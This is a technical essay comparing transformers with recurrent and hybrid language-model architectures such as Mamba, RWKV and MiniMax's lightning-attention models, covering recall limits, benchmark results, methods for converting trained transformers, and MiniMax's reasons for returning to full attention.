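Suppose a model has to store a phone book in a state of 128 16-bit values, or 2,048 bits, and then look up numbers from it. A random ten-digit phone number contains $\log_2 10^{10}\approx 33.2$ bits of information, so the state can hold at most 61 phone numbers, even if the names take no space. With 62 entries, the model can't answer every possible question correctly, however well it has been trained. Doubling the size of the state raises the limit to 123 entries.

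A transformer's growing cache has no such limit. The transformer can also copy with a simple method, matching the last few tokens with their earlier occurrence and outputting whatever came next. Jelassi and colleagues proved that two layers are enough for this.

In practice, Mamba failed well below the theoretical limit. Jelassi and colleagues gave phone books to the released Mamba and Pythia models and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. The smallest Pythia was also better at copying ordinary text, although the largest Mamba's state had enough bits to store it. When the researchers trained models from scratch to copy strings of up to 300 letters, transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba.

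Prompt order made a large difference. In a related lookup task, the recurrent models did about as well as the best transformer when the query came before the text. They could then keep the matching part and drop the rest. When the query comes last, a recurrent model has to store everything it might be asked about, while a transformer can look back at the full text.

### Nvidia's test at 8 billion parameters

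These experiments used small models, and larger ones with more training might have overcome the problem. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), a team at Nvidia that included Gu and Dao, tested this in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. They trained a transformer, a Mamba, a Mamba-2 and a hybrid, all with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. They then trained all of these designs on 3.5 trillion tokens except the original Mamba, which had trained almost three times more slowly than Mamba-2.

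Of the hybrid's 56 layers, four are attention layers, 24 are Mamba-2 layers, and 28 process each token separately. In smaller experiments, the loss had been lowest when about 8% of the layers used attention.

After 3.5 trillion tokens, the scores were:

| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 standard tasks, average | 53.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 |
| MMLU with five examples | 50.1 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
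| Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2) | 53.4 | 51.9 | 58.7 |
| Nine long-document tasks, average | 40.7 | 34.3 | 40.8 |
| 13 synthetic long-text tasks (RULER), average | 77.6 | 52.1 | 82.0 |

The pure Mamba-2 model beat the transformer on average across the standard tasks. But it lost on MMLU with five examples in the prompt and on two reading tests, SQuAD v2 and RACE, and fell far behind on long texts. The hybrid beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, though by only 0.2 points on RACE. Pure Mamba-2 scored higher than the hybrid on six of the 12, mostly by less than half a point, so the attention layers mainly helped with particular kinds of task.

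The Mamba models' weakness on MMLU was less serious than it first seemed. After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, the transformer scored 46.3% on the usual five-shot test, in which the prompt includes five solved questions, while Mamba scored 28.0% and Mamba-2 29.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Waleffe and colleagues then removed the lettered options and scored the models on the probability they gave to the text of each answer. All three scored between 38% and 40%. The Mamba models had evidently learned the same facts but not how to connect an answer with its letter. With 3.5 trillion tokens of training, the transformer's lead over Mamba-2 in the usual format shrank from 17 points to 1.4.

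More training didn't eliminate the recurrent models' mistakes on the phone-book test. The transformer answered almost perfectly on phone books of up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training texts. Both recurrent models started making mistakes at about 500 tokens, and Mamba-2 still failed on books longer than about 1,000 tokens after training on 3.5 trillion. Its wrong answers often shared several digits with the right number, so it had kept an approximate version of the entry. Naming the person before the list helped the recurrent models, but they still made mistakes on books shorter than 4,096 tokens.

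The counting limit can't explain this failure. Each of the Mamba-2 model's 56 layers keeps $8{,}192\times128$ numbers, or about 59 million in total. At 16 bits each, that is enough to store 28 million phone numbers by the calculation above, and a phone book of 1,000 tokens probably has at most about a hundred.

Overlap between keys is a more likely cause. Mamba-2's keys have 128 entries, so at most 128 keys in any one head can avoid overlapping. Every token that the layer doesn't skip writes to the state, so a few hundred tokens are enough to blur the stored values. Training probably matters too, since a model rarely needs to remember random digits to predict ordinary text. Lindqvist and Orvieto's DeltaNet layer recalled thousands of pairs when they trained it on recall alone, and Waleffe and colleagues expected training on phone books to help their models too.

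Four attention layers solved the problem without any special training. The hybrid answered perfectly on phone books of up to 5,500 tokens, and a version trained further on long texts did so at more than 150,000. However, the hybrid scored lower than the transformer on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, by 42.2 to 48.6 after Waleffe and colleagues extended both models' context windows to 16,000 tokens. They suspected that irrelevant documents had disturbed the recurrent state.

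### Mamba-3 and the tests of 2026

*Mamba-3* (2026), by Lahoti, Li and colleagues, again including Gu and Dao, changed the layer in three ways. First, each update also uses the previous token's input, which makes the step from continuous time to tokens more accurate. Second, the state can rotate as well as fade. Third, a version called MIMO does up to four times as much arithmetic per update without a large loss of speed. This change was made because a GPU generating text with Mamba spends most of its time moving the state and does only about 2.5 operations per byte moved.

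Rotation lets a layer track whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of 1s. The layer has to switch between two states at each 1, which it can do by rotating half a turn but not by fading. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, Mamba-2 scored 0.9 on this task and Mamba-3 scored 100. A one-layer LSTM can also do it, so Mamba-3 has regained an ability that its predecessors lost in exchange for speed.

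Rotation also seems to help with ordinary text. In *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, Liang and Song (2026) switched it off in some layers of trained models. Predictions that rely on facts from training changed little, but those that rely on the preceding passage became much worse. In models trained from scratch, rotation raised the average score on a long-document benchmark from 10.6 to 13.2 at 444 million parameters but didn't raise it at 187 million.

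None of this closed the recall gap. Lahoti and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens:

| Model | Common-sense and science questions, average | Web pages (SWDE) | Regulatory documents (FDA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 55.4 | 48.9 | 58.4 |
| Mamba-2 | 55.7 | 30.7 | 23.7 |
| Mamba-3 | 56.4 | 28.5 | 23.4 |
| Mamba-3, MIMO version | 57.6 | 36.3 | 29.3 |

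Mamba-3 had a higher average score than the transformer, but was no better than Mamba-2 at finding facts in documents. The MIMO version closed part of the gap. A hybrid with one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers scored 58.5 on the web pages and 65.9 on the regulatory documents, higher than the transformer on both. The pure models did better than the transformer on texts of 4,096 tokens, twice the training length. At that length, the transformer failed every test of finding a hidden sentence, while Mamba-3 found between 34% and 88%, depending on the test.

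*Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger state would close the recall gap. Models of about 150 million parameters were trained to find a pair of tokens in a sequence and output the three that followed. Larger states helped both Mamba and Mamba-2, but even the largest didn't match a standard transformer. The best hybrids learned the task faster than either and needed about a tenth as much data as the pure recurrent models. A transformer without position information learned as slowly as the recurrent models, so attention was only part of the standard transformer's advantage. Transformers outperformed the hybrids at reporting a token's position.

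In *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026) studied models that must learn a pattern from examples in the text. They proved that when the model must look up an earlier item by its content, a state-space model with Mamba-style gates needs exponentially more width than softmax attention to do equally well. The proof bounds the number of entries needed in the state, not the number of bits, so storing each entry more precisely doesn't help. When the relevant item is always at a known distance, state-space models have the advantage because they need less memory. The theory covers simplified models, but it matches the pattern in the experiments.

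### How much the recall gap explains

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained a pure Mamba model at a practical size, with 7 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion training tokens. Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues (2024) reported in *Falcon Mamba* that it surpassed Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two leading open transformers, and led existing hybrids on a public leaderboard. The data and training methods differed between these models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture. But it does show that a competitive pure model could be built despite immature software.

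Pure Mamba competed less well with the hybrids than with the transformer, and memory use in the Nvidia models shows why. For a text of 32,768 tokens at two bytes per number, the transformer's cache takes 16 GiB. The hybrid needs about 560 MiB, because it has few attention layers and uses grouped-query attention in them. The pure Mamba-2 model needs 112 MiB. Moving from the transformer to the hybrid saves more than 15 GiB and improves the standard scores, while removing the last four attention layers saves less than half a gibibyte more and makes recall unreliable. At a million tokens, the hybrid's cache reaches 16 GiB, so removing those layers would again save a lot of memory. But people who submit texts that long often want the model to find something in them, which requires reliable recall.

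Incumbency is a poor explanation for this outcome because, as with Qwen3.5, a laboratory that builds a hybrid has already done most of the work of switching. Nvidia itself later used hybrids in its Nemotron models. The recall deficit is therefore probably the main reason pure Mamba lost to hybrids, though it can't explain why some laboratories still use plain transformers.

Earlier work on tuning methods for transformers may still have made the recall deficit look larger than it had to be. Waleffe and colleagues used the same training settings for all their models, after smaller tests suggested that this was fair, but they note that many of the long-document prompts had been optimised for transformers. None of these studies trained a large pure model with a recipe designed to improve recall, but Mamba's inventors don't appear to expect such a recipe to be enough. In the Mamba-3 paper, Lahoti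 and colleagues predict that linear layers will mostly appear in hybrids, because a fixed-size state is naturally weak at retrieval.

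## RWKV and the conversion of trained transformers into recurrent models

RWKV is a recurrent design that Bo Peng started as an independent developer. It has grown as an open project outside the large laboratories and now belongs to the Linux Foundation's AI and data group. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented its seventh version in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*. The 18 contributors came from universities, small companies and EleutherAI, the open research group behind the Pythia models. They released the code and models for anyone to use.

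### What an RWKV layer computes

The letters stand for four quantities that the layer works with: receptance, a decay weight, a key and a value. RWKV-4, from 2023, keeps a running weighted average for each entry of the value list. Leaving aside an extra weight for the newest token, the average is

$$\frac{\sum_{i\le t}e^{k_i-(t-i)w}\,v_i}{\sum_{i\le t}e^{k_i-(t-i)w}}$$

The layer updates both sums by multiplying them by $e^{-w}$ and adding a term for the new token. The receptance then sets how much of the average passes through. An earlier token's weight depends on its own key and its age, but not on a query from the current token. RWKV-4 therefore can't look up an earlier token by its content, which may be why an early RWKV did so badly on repeated rare pairs in the tests by Arora and colleagues.

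RWKV-5 replaced the average with a matrix state like that of linear attention, and RWKV-6 made the decay depend on the current token, as Mamba does. RWKV-7 also removes old content before it writes:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}\big(\mathrm{diag}(w_t)-\kappa_t(a_t\odot\kappa_t)^\top\big)+v_tk_t^\top$$

Here $w_t$ decays the state, $\kappa_t$ is a key that identifies what to remove, and $a_t$ sets how much of it to remove. With no decay, full removal and $\kappa_t=k_t$, the update is the delta rule, which DeltaNet also uses.

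In the earlier invented example, storing the value 10 under the overlapping key (0.6, 0.8) changed the state from (5, 3) to (11, 11), so the query (1, 0) returned 11 instead of 5. The delta rule computes what the original state returns for the new key, which is 5.4, and stores only the missing 4.6 under that key. The state becomes (7.76, 6.68). The new key now returns 10, and the old query returns 7.76, which is still wrong but much closer to 5.

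RWKV-7 generalises this rule by allowing different keys for removal and writing, and by setting the decay and removal strength separately for each entry. Peng and colleagues proved that a fixed number of such layers can recognise every regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with finitely many states can check. Transformers can't do this if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds. The released language models allow only some of the updates that the design permits, because the full range made training unstable.

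### Small budgets and the question of a fair test

The largest RWKV-4 model had 14 billion parameters and trained on about 330 billion tokens. Its developers reported that it performed about as well as transformers of similar size and training. The largest RWKV-7 model has only 2.9 billion parameters, but the RWKV-7 models trained on up to 5.6 trillion tokens. Peng and colleagues report that the 2.9-billion-parameter model matched the best models of about its size in English and beat them across other languages, despite training on far fewer tokens than its main rivals. That is a good result for a small project, but it doesn't show how much the architecture contributed, because the project used its own data and started from the weights of earlier RWKV versions.

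Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small transformer, on 36 trillion tokens. This took about 18 times the compute used for the largest RWKV-7 model, by the usual estimate of $6ND$ operations. Kimi K3 has almost a thousand times as many parameters as that RWKV model. RWKV's absence from the leading models is weak evidence about the design, because nobody has trained an RWKV model with comparable compute.

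RWKV has neither won nor lost a fair test. The closest substitute is Nvidia's equal-budget comparison at 8 billion parameters, in which pure Mamba-2 did well on standard tasks but made mistakes when looking up phone numbers. RWKV-7 manages its state more precisely than Mamba-2, so it might do better, though its state is also fixed in size. RWKV's place in the rankings probably reflects mostly its resources, but the doubts about its recall come from fairer tests of related designs.

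### Converting a finished transformer

Converting a trained transformer avoids most of the compute needed to train a recurrent model from scratch. Developers replace the transformer's attention layers with recurrent ones and retrain it briefly. LoLCATs, a 2024 method, needed only 40 million tokens because it trained small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. A version with only linear attention scored below random guessing on MMLU, so LoLCATs also uses softmax attention over a short window of recent tokens.

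Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*, kept the models purely recurrent. They converted Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to layers based on RWKV-6 and RWKV-7, and named the results QRWKV6 and QRWKV7. They first copied the attention layers' query, key, value and output weights into the corresponding parts of the new layers. Training then had three steps:

| Step | What the model learns | Tokens | Text length | Hours on eight GPUs, 72-billion-parameter model |
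|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each new layer reproduces the output of the attention layer it replaces | 100 million | 512 | 7.5 |
| 2 | The whole model reproduces the transformer's next-token probabilities | 500 million | 512 | 54 |
| 3 | The model predicts the next token in longer texts, without the transformer's help | 100 million | 16,384 | About 6 |

In step 2, the loss at each position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's probabilities $p_T$ and the converted model's probabilities $p_S$:

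$$\sum_y p_T(y)\,\ln\frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}$$

The loss is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to the next token. If the transformer gives two possible tokens 90% and 10% and the converted model gives them 60% and 40%, the loss is 0.23 nats. The transformer's probabilities give the converted model much more information than the correct token alone would, which helps to explain why the conversion needs so little text.

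Converting the 72-billion-parameter model cost less than $2,000. Goldstein and colleagues think the conversion works because most of a transformer's knowledge is stored outside the attention layers, in the parts that process each token separately. The converted model did surprisingly well even when the new layers started with random weights, though consistently worse than with copied weights. Skipping step 1 left the loss permanently higher.

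The choice of recurrent layer also affected accuracy. The original 7-billion-parameter transformer scored 71.7% on MMLU. Versions converted from it scored 54.9% with plain linear attention, about 66% with RWKV-6 layers and 68.2% with RWKV-7 layers. On five other short tests, the RWKV-7 version averaged 73.7% and the transformer 73.5%.

Converted models did much worse than the original transformers on longer tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a converted 7-billion-parameter model scored 61.4% against the transformer's 85.9%. On the RULER long-text tasks at 16,384 tokens, it scored 16.5% against 69.7%. Goldstein and colleagues also converted Qwen3-8B, which generates written reasoning before its answer. Raising the response limit from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens improved the original's score on a mathematics test from 41.4% to 59.9%, but the converted model's only from 25.9% to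 27.6%. This small gain matters because long reasoning is one of the main uses for more efficient generation.

### A sliding window that needs no training

*Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron et al., 2026) compares conversions like these with a much simpler change, which leaves a transformer's weights alone and lets each token attend only to the first four tokens of the text and the 60 most recent ones. Softmax attention weights have to sum to one, and transformers learn to put unneeded attention on the opening tokens, so the model breaks down if those tokens are removed.

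On average across several models, this untrained window kept 93.2% of the original MMLU score and QRWKV6 kept 92.4%. On six short tests together, they kept 99.0% and 99.1%. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show what those averages conceal:

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval (short programs) | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 74.2 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 98.6 |
| 64-token window | 70.3 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 4.0 |
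| 512-token window | – | 41.7 | 39.6 | 22.7 |
| QRWKV6 | 66.1 | 2.8 | 40.9 | 5.0 |
| QRWKV7 | 68.2 | 29.6 | 45.1 | 10.9 |

The MMLU comparison overstates the window's advantage. The column is for tests with five example questions, but its QRWKV scores are identical to those Goldstein and colleagues measured with no examples. For QwQ-32B, another of the transformers tested, the window's scores match the original model's exactly on all six tests, probably because of a copying error. Without that model, the window's average falls to 92.5%. When the 7-billion-parameter QRWKV7 is compared with its original under the same conditions, it keeps 95% of the original's MMLU score, as much as the window does.

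So the two are roughly tied on MMLU, but even a tie weakens developers' evidence that conversion preserved quality. A model that can look back only 60 tokens in each layer has hardly any long-range memory, yet it passes the tests they used, which mostly measure knowledge in parts of the network that conversion leaves in place. In GSM8K, by contrast, the model has to write out a solution, and the question probably slides out of a 64-token window before the model has finished.

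The size of the loss depends heavily on how the test is run. In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) measured a GSM8K score of 27.4% for the same QRWKV6 model that scored 2.8% here, while the original model scored 91.9%. The 2.8% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the model's mathematical ability, but the loss was very large in both tests. Raje and colleagues also tested the models on finding facts hidden in long texts, where QRWKV6 scored 0.1% and the original scored 100%.

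Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues recommend the window to anyone who needs a small, fixed memory. A 512-token window had the best average on the mathematics and programming tests for every model they tried, although QRWKV7 was better at programming. But all these fixed-memory models did far worse than full attention on long texts, and the comparison left out hybrids that keep full attention in some layers.

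### Hybrid conversions

Raje and colleagues kept every fourth attention layer and replaced the rest with Gated DeltaNet. They also changed the training, because they suspected that the usual method caused part of the loss. In step 2 of RADLADS, the converted model is trained only on correct, ready-made text. When it generates its own text, a small mistake enters the recurrent state and affects every later prediction, and the model has not been trained to recover. In Raje and colleagues' method, the converted model generates the training text itself, and the original transformer supplies its probabilities for each position in that text. The passages grow from 512 to 32,000 tokens over the course of training.

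They tested this explanation by training the same hybrid on different texts. After 400 million tokens, it solved 33.3% of the problems in AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, when trained on its own output, compared with 17.1% when trained on existing texts and 17.5% when trained on text from the original transformer. Much of the apparent loss in performance from conversion was therefore due to the training method. The test used only hybrids, so it doesn't show whether pure recurrent models would recover too.

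After training on about 3 billion tokens in total, a converted Qwen3-4B found hidden facts in texts of up to 32,000 tokens as reliably as the original. It averaged 67.6% on mathematics, against 81.1% for the original. A converted 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi came closer to its original, with 72.2% against 77.3%. But on short common-sense and knowledge tests, the two hybrids kept only 87% and 94% of their originals' scores, so this training preserved long-text abilities partly by sacrificing short-text ones.

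At Amazon, Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026) used far more training in *Priming*, where they replaced half the attention layers in Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. To decide which half, they limited one layer at a time to a 2,048-token attention window and measured how much worse the model became at long-text tasks. They kept full attention in the layers where this hurt performance most. At 128,000 tokens, hybrids designed this way kept 82% of the transformer's score, while hybrids with evenly spaced attention layers kept 52%.

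Scoring layers one at a time can miss combinations that matter, but there are about 9 billion ways to choose which 18 of 36 layers keep full attention, too many to test each one. In *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead gave every layer an adjustable mixture of full and linear attention. They tuned all the mixtures together, with a penalty for using full attention, then kept full attention in the layers that still relied on it most. This selection used 20 million tokens, compared with 20 to 50 billion for some earlier methods.

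The reasoning versions of the Amazon models were trained on about 150 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the 36 trillion used for Qwen3. Their best recurrent layer was Gated KalmaNet, which uses all earlier keys to determine what to remove from the state. The table shows averages over eight tests of mathematics, science, programming, tool use and instruction following.

| Model | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
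|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 as released | 55.3 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3 with the same reasoning training as the hybrids | 57.4 | 64.1 |
| Hybrid with Gated KalmaNet | 56.8 | 63.0 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | 55.1 | – |

The Gated KalmaNet hybrids beat the released models at both sizes, but the second row shows that the gain came from the extra training. At 32 billion parameters, the transformer improved by 4.9 points and the hybrid by 3.8, so changing the architecture lowered the score by about one point. The hybrids also did worse than the released models on one of the two tool-use tests. On long-text tasks, hybrids trained to follow instructions trailed an equally trained transformer. The gap reached about 3.5% at the smaller size, with either Gated KalmaNet or Gated DeltaNet layers, and about 5% at the larger.

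These experiments are also a better response to the sliding-window challenge. Chattopadhyay and colleagues built a hybrid with 512-token windows instead of recurrent layers and trained it the same way. Every hybrid with recurrent layers beat it on long texts by at least 5.5%, even though the windows used two to four times as much memory as the recurrent states. A window may be the best choice when there is no budget for retraining, but a recurrent layer is more useful alongside full attention once both are properly trained.

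Most of the speed gain comes from serving more users at once. Removing a fraction $r$ of the attention layers reduces each text's cache to $1-r$ of its original size, so a server whose memory is full can handle $1/(1-r)$ times as many texts, or twice as many with half the layers removed. On texts of 128,000 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter hybrids generated up to 2.3 times as many tokens per second as the transformer, and the 32-billion-parameter hybrids about 2.1 times as many. At 16,000 tokens, the larger hybrids were only 1.35 to 1.53 times as fast. The larger Gated KalmaNet hybrid took 32% longer than the transformer to read a 16,000-token prompt and produce its first token, but 10% less time at 128,000 tokens.

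### The remaining cost of entry

Turning Qwen3-32B into a reasoning hybrid took about $3\times10^{22}$ operations by the $6ND$ estimate. That is roughly as many as training the 14-billion-parameter RWKV-4 from scratch took in 2023, and less than a two-hundredth of what training Qwen3-32B took. A group with RWKV's resources could therefore build a competitive hybrid without a large laboratory's budget. Rival architectures also benefit partly from the transformer's head start, because they can reuse training that others have paid for.

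However, the method works better for designs that resemble attention. Goldstein and colleagues found that components with no counterpart in the original transformer helped little, probably because the retraining was too short for the model to learn to use them. They had to modify both RWKV designs before conversion worked well, and they warn that each new architecture needs careful testing. A layer built to be interpretable might need larger changes, and a poor result after conversion wouldn't show how well the layer would do if trained from scratch.

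Conversion also requires a strong transformer with public weights, so somebody still has to train one. The best hybrids have roughly matched transformers that received the same extra training. For a company that already has a good transformer, the main reason to convert it is cheaper serving on long texts. A company planning to train its next model from scratch would also want to know whether a hybrid learns more from the same data, which can't be determined from conversion.

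## MiniMax: from linear attention back to full attention, then to sparse attention

In January 2025 MiniMax released a very large hybrid model that it had trained from scratch, an experiment that RWKV's developers could not afford. Nine months later it went back to full attention, and in 2026 it moved to sparse attention. It published reasons for each choice, but the evidence behind them varies in quality.

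### Seven lightning layers to one full-attention layer

MiniMax-Text-01 is a mixture-of-experts model with 456 billion parameters, of which each token uses 45.9 billion. Ten of its 80 layers use full attention, one after every seven layers of linear attention. According to *MiniMax-01* (2025), MiniMax chose the model's total size so that a single machine with eight GPUs could process more than a million tokens.

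The linear layers use lightning attention, a fast way of computing a simple kind of linear attention. To keep a GPU busy without comparing all pairs of tokens, this method cuts the text into blocks of $B$ tokens, compares tokens directly within a block, and uses the state for everything before it. If the rows of $Q_b$, $K_b$ and $V_b$ hold the queries, keys and values of block $b$, then

$$O_b=\big[(Q_bK_b^\top)\odot M\big]V_b+Q_b\,S_{b-1},\qquad S_b=S_{b-1}+K_b^\top V_b$$

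The mask $M$ removes later tokens, and $S$ is the transpose of the state in the earlier formulas. The actual layer also decays the state at a fixed rate. For $n$ tokens, the work is about $nBd+nd^2$, which is proportional to $n$. In MiniMax's speed test on 3-billion-parameter models, lightning attention was the only linear method that trained faster than FlashAttention-2, a highly optimised version of full attention.

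The layer is simpler than Mamba or Gated DeltaNet. The amount it forgets doesn't depend on the current token, and it doesn't correct old entries before adding new ones.

Before building the large model, MiniMax compared softmax, pure lightning and hybrid models at six sizes, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Pure lightning attention did about as well as softmax on most tasks but badly at finding a sentence hidden in a long text, so MiniMax judged it unsuitable for language models. The hybrids beat softmax at this. With $C$ for training compute, the fitted losses were

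$$L_{\text{softmax}}=3.7087\,C^{-0.0798},\qquad L_{\text{hybrid}}=3.4797\,C^{-0.0763}$$

The hybrid had lower loss than the full-attention model at the tested budgets, but its fitted loss falls slightly more slowly as compute increases. Setting the two fitted losses equal gives the hybrid a compute multiplier proportional to $C^{-0.044}$, which shrinks by about 10% with every tenfold increase in compute. The exponents are so close that this may be noise, but the fits gave no reason to expect the hybrid's advantage to grow with scale.

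A larger test used mixture-of-experts models with 28 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The hybrid beat the softmax model on six of eight benchmarks. It scored 49.5 against 49.3 on MMLU and 32.2 against 28.2 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

The finished model matched leading commercial models of the time on many tests:

| Test | MiniMax-Text-01 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
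|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.5 | 85.7 | 88.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 54.4 | 46.0 | 65.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 77.4 | 76.6 | 74.1 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 86.9 | 90.2 | 93.7 |
| Long documents (LongBench v2, with reasoning) | 56.5 | 51.4 | 46.7 |

In June 2025 the company released M1, a reasoning model built on the same hybrid network. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) estimates that M1 needed about a quarter of the compute of DeepSeek-R1, a leading open reasoning model, to generate 100,000 tokens. M1 scored 86.0% on AIME 2024, between the original R1 (79.8%) and its updated version (91.4%). On a test of retrieving passages from conversations of 128,000 tokens, it scored 73.4%, compared with 51.5% for the updated R1.

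### A deficit that small models didn't show

M2, released in October 2025, has full attention in all 62 layers. MiniMax-Text-01 and M2 both store eight sets of keys and values in each full-attention layer, so if the sets are the same size, M2's cache takes 6.2 times as much memory per token as MiniMax-Text-01's. M2 is otherwise much smaller, with 230 billion parameters, and uses 9.8 billion of them for each token.

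Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, gave the company's reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Sun wrote that small hybrids had looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks, but a larger one had clear deficits in complex multi-hop reasoning. A multi-hop question requires several facts, each of which helps to find the next.

Sun doesn't explain why the deficit appeared only at scale, but one possible reason is that errors compound over a chain of lookups. If one model succeeds at each lookup 99.5% of the time and another 98%, they look almost equal on single lookups. Over ten lookups, they succeed 95% and 82% of the time. A small model may be too weak to finish the chain with either kind of attention, which would hide the difference. In MiniMax's 28-billion-parameter test, the softmax model solved only 4.6% of the MATH problems and the hybrid 6.8%, so the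 test was unlikely to reveal a problem with long reasoning.

Sun gives no scores for the deficit, and neither does the attention section of the company's later technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). The omission is serious because the deficit was the main objection to the hybrid's quality. Nvidia's experiment offers some independent support for the claim, since its 8-billion-parameter hybrid trailed the transformer on HotpotQA, another multi-hop test.

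MiniMax tried to repair the weakness by developing proxy tests, which were easier to run and meant to predict performance on the hard tasks. It then improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on the proxies. Sun didn't know whether the proxies would still predict real performance in a larger model, or whether there were other weaknesses that nobody had looked for, and the company hadn't run the experiments to find out.

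Tests precise enough to detect small differences between models would have been expensive. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference of two percentage points between success rates near 50% takes about 9,800 independent questions per model. That is affordable with multiple-choice questions, but much less so with long programming tasks. Results also depend on the training data and the optimiser, and Sun warned that they might reverse from one month's data to the next.

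### Precision trouble in reinforcement learning

Sun's second complaint about quality concerned numerical precision. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. Laboratories usually generate the answers with one program, built for speed, and compute the updates with another. Both programs should assign the same probability to each token. For M1, the correlation between their probabilities was only a little above 0.9, and the reward didn't grow.

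MiniMax traced most of the error to very large numbers in the output layer, which turns the network's final result into token probabilities. Raising that layer's precision to 32 bits brought the correlation above 0.99, and training then worked.

This is weak evidence against linear attention, since transformers have the same kind of output layer. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes the mismatch as a general problem in reinforcement learning and attributes it to differences in arithmetic, software and how work is divided among GPUs. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) attributes the mismatch to BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and reports that using FP16 instead nearly eliminates it. MiniMax hadn't seen the problem in smaller softmax models, but those were also dense (every token used all their parameters), so attention wasn't the only difference.

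Sun's broader claim, that linear attention is far more sensitive to low precision than full attention, is more plausible. A rounding error in a recurrent state can affect every later token, whereas an error in a KV cache stays in one token's entry. MiniMax also linked a training problem in M1 directly to lightning attention. Lengthening the training texts too quickly could make the updates explode, and the company attributed this to different fading rates in early and late layers. It solved the problem by extending the texts from 32,000 to a million tokens in four stages.

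### Speculative decoding and weak software support

The remaining reasons concerned serving. According to Sun, linear attention in theory needs less computation than full attention once the context reaches a few thousand tokens, but the available software didn't achieve that saving. Even in training, many linear layers spent their time moving data rather than calculating. Prefix caching also mattered because MiniMax's users often continued conversations that the server had already processed.

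Speculative decoding was another difficulty. Generation is slow largely because the hardware has to read the model's weights again for each new token. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one parallel pass. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself. If each guess has a probability $a$ of passing, three guesses give an average of

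$$1+a+a^2+a^3$$

tokens per pass, or 2.95 when $a=0.8$. As Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, points out, M2.5 and M2.7 have three small built-in modules that can provide such guesses, but the serving software still has to support them.

When a transformer rejects a guessed token during speculative decoding, the server deletes that token's entries from the KV cache. For a recurrent layer, the server needs an earlier copy of the state or has to recompute it, as with prefix caching. In MiniMax-Text-01, one copy of all the linear layers' states takes 140 MiB at two bytes per number, while the ten full-attention layers add 40 KiB to the cache for each token. Keeping a copy for every guess is feasible, but it uses memory and time that speculative decoding is supposed to save.

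These problems arise mostly because full attention is already the standard, and Sun thought they all looked solvable. MiniMax had written its own serving software for MiniMax-Text-01, including support for prefix caching. But it wanted outsiders to be able to deploy M2, and they depended on public software designed around full attention.

### What the M2 ablation tested

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* does contain a numerical comparison, but for a different design. MiniMax took models with full attention, replaced some of it with sliding-window attention, and continued pretraining for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. It varied the proportion of sliding-window attention, mixed the two kinds between and within layers, and changed how the model represents positions. None of the variants matched full attention on retrieval, multi-hop reasoning and learning from examples in the prompt.

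| Test after pretraining | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER at 32,000 tokens, word extraction | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER at 128,000 tokens, word extraction | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER at 32,000 tokens, several hidden facts | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER at 128,000 tokens, several hidden facts | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translation into English from a grammar book | 60.0 | 45.0 |
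| Translation from English from a grammar book | 44.8 | 27.2 |

In the word-extraction task, the model has to name the most common words in a long list, so it needs information from the whole list. In the translation test, the model gets a grammar book of Kalamang, a language with very little text online, and has to use it to translate. Both tests require much more than the recent text that a window lets the model see.

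MiniMax also compared the models after training them to follow instructions and act as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools. Full attention led on five of seven agent tests:

| Agent test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 26.7 | 23.8 |
| Web research in Chinese (BrowseComp-zh) | 32.8 | 28.7 |
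| General assistance (GAIA-103) | 53.4 | 51.5 |
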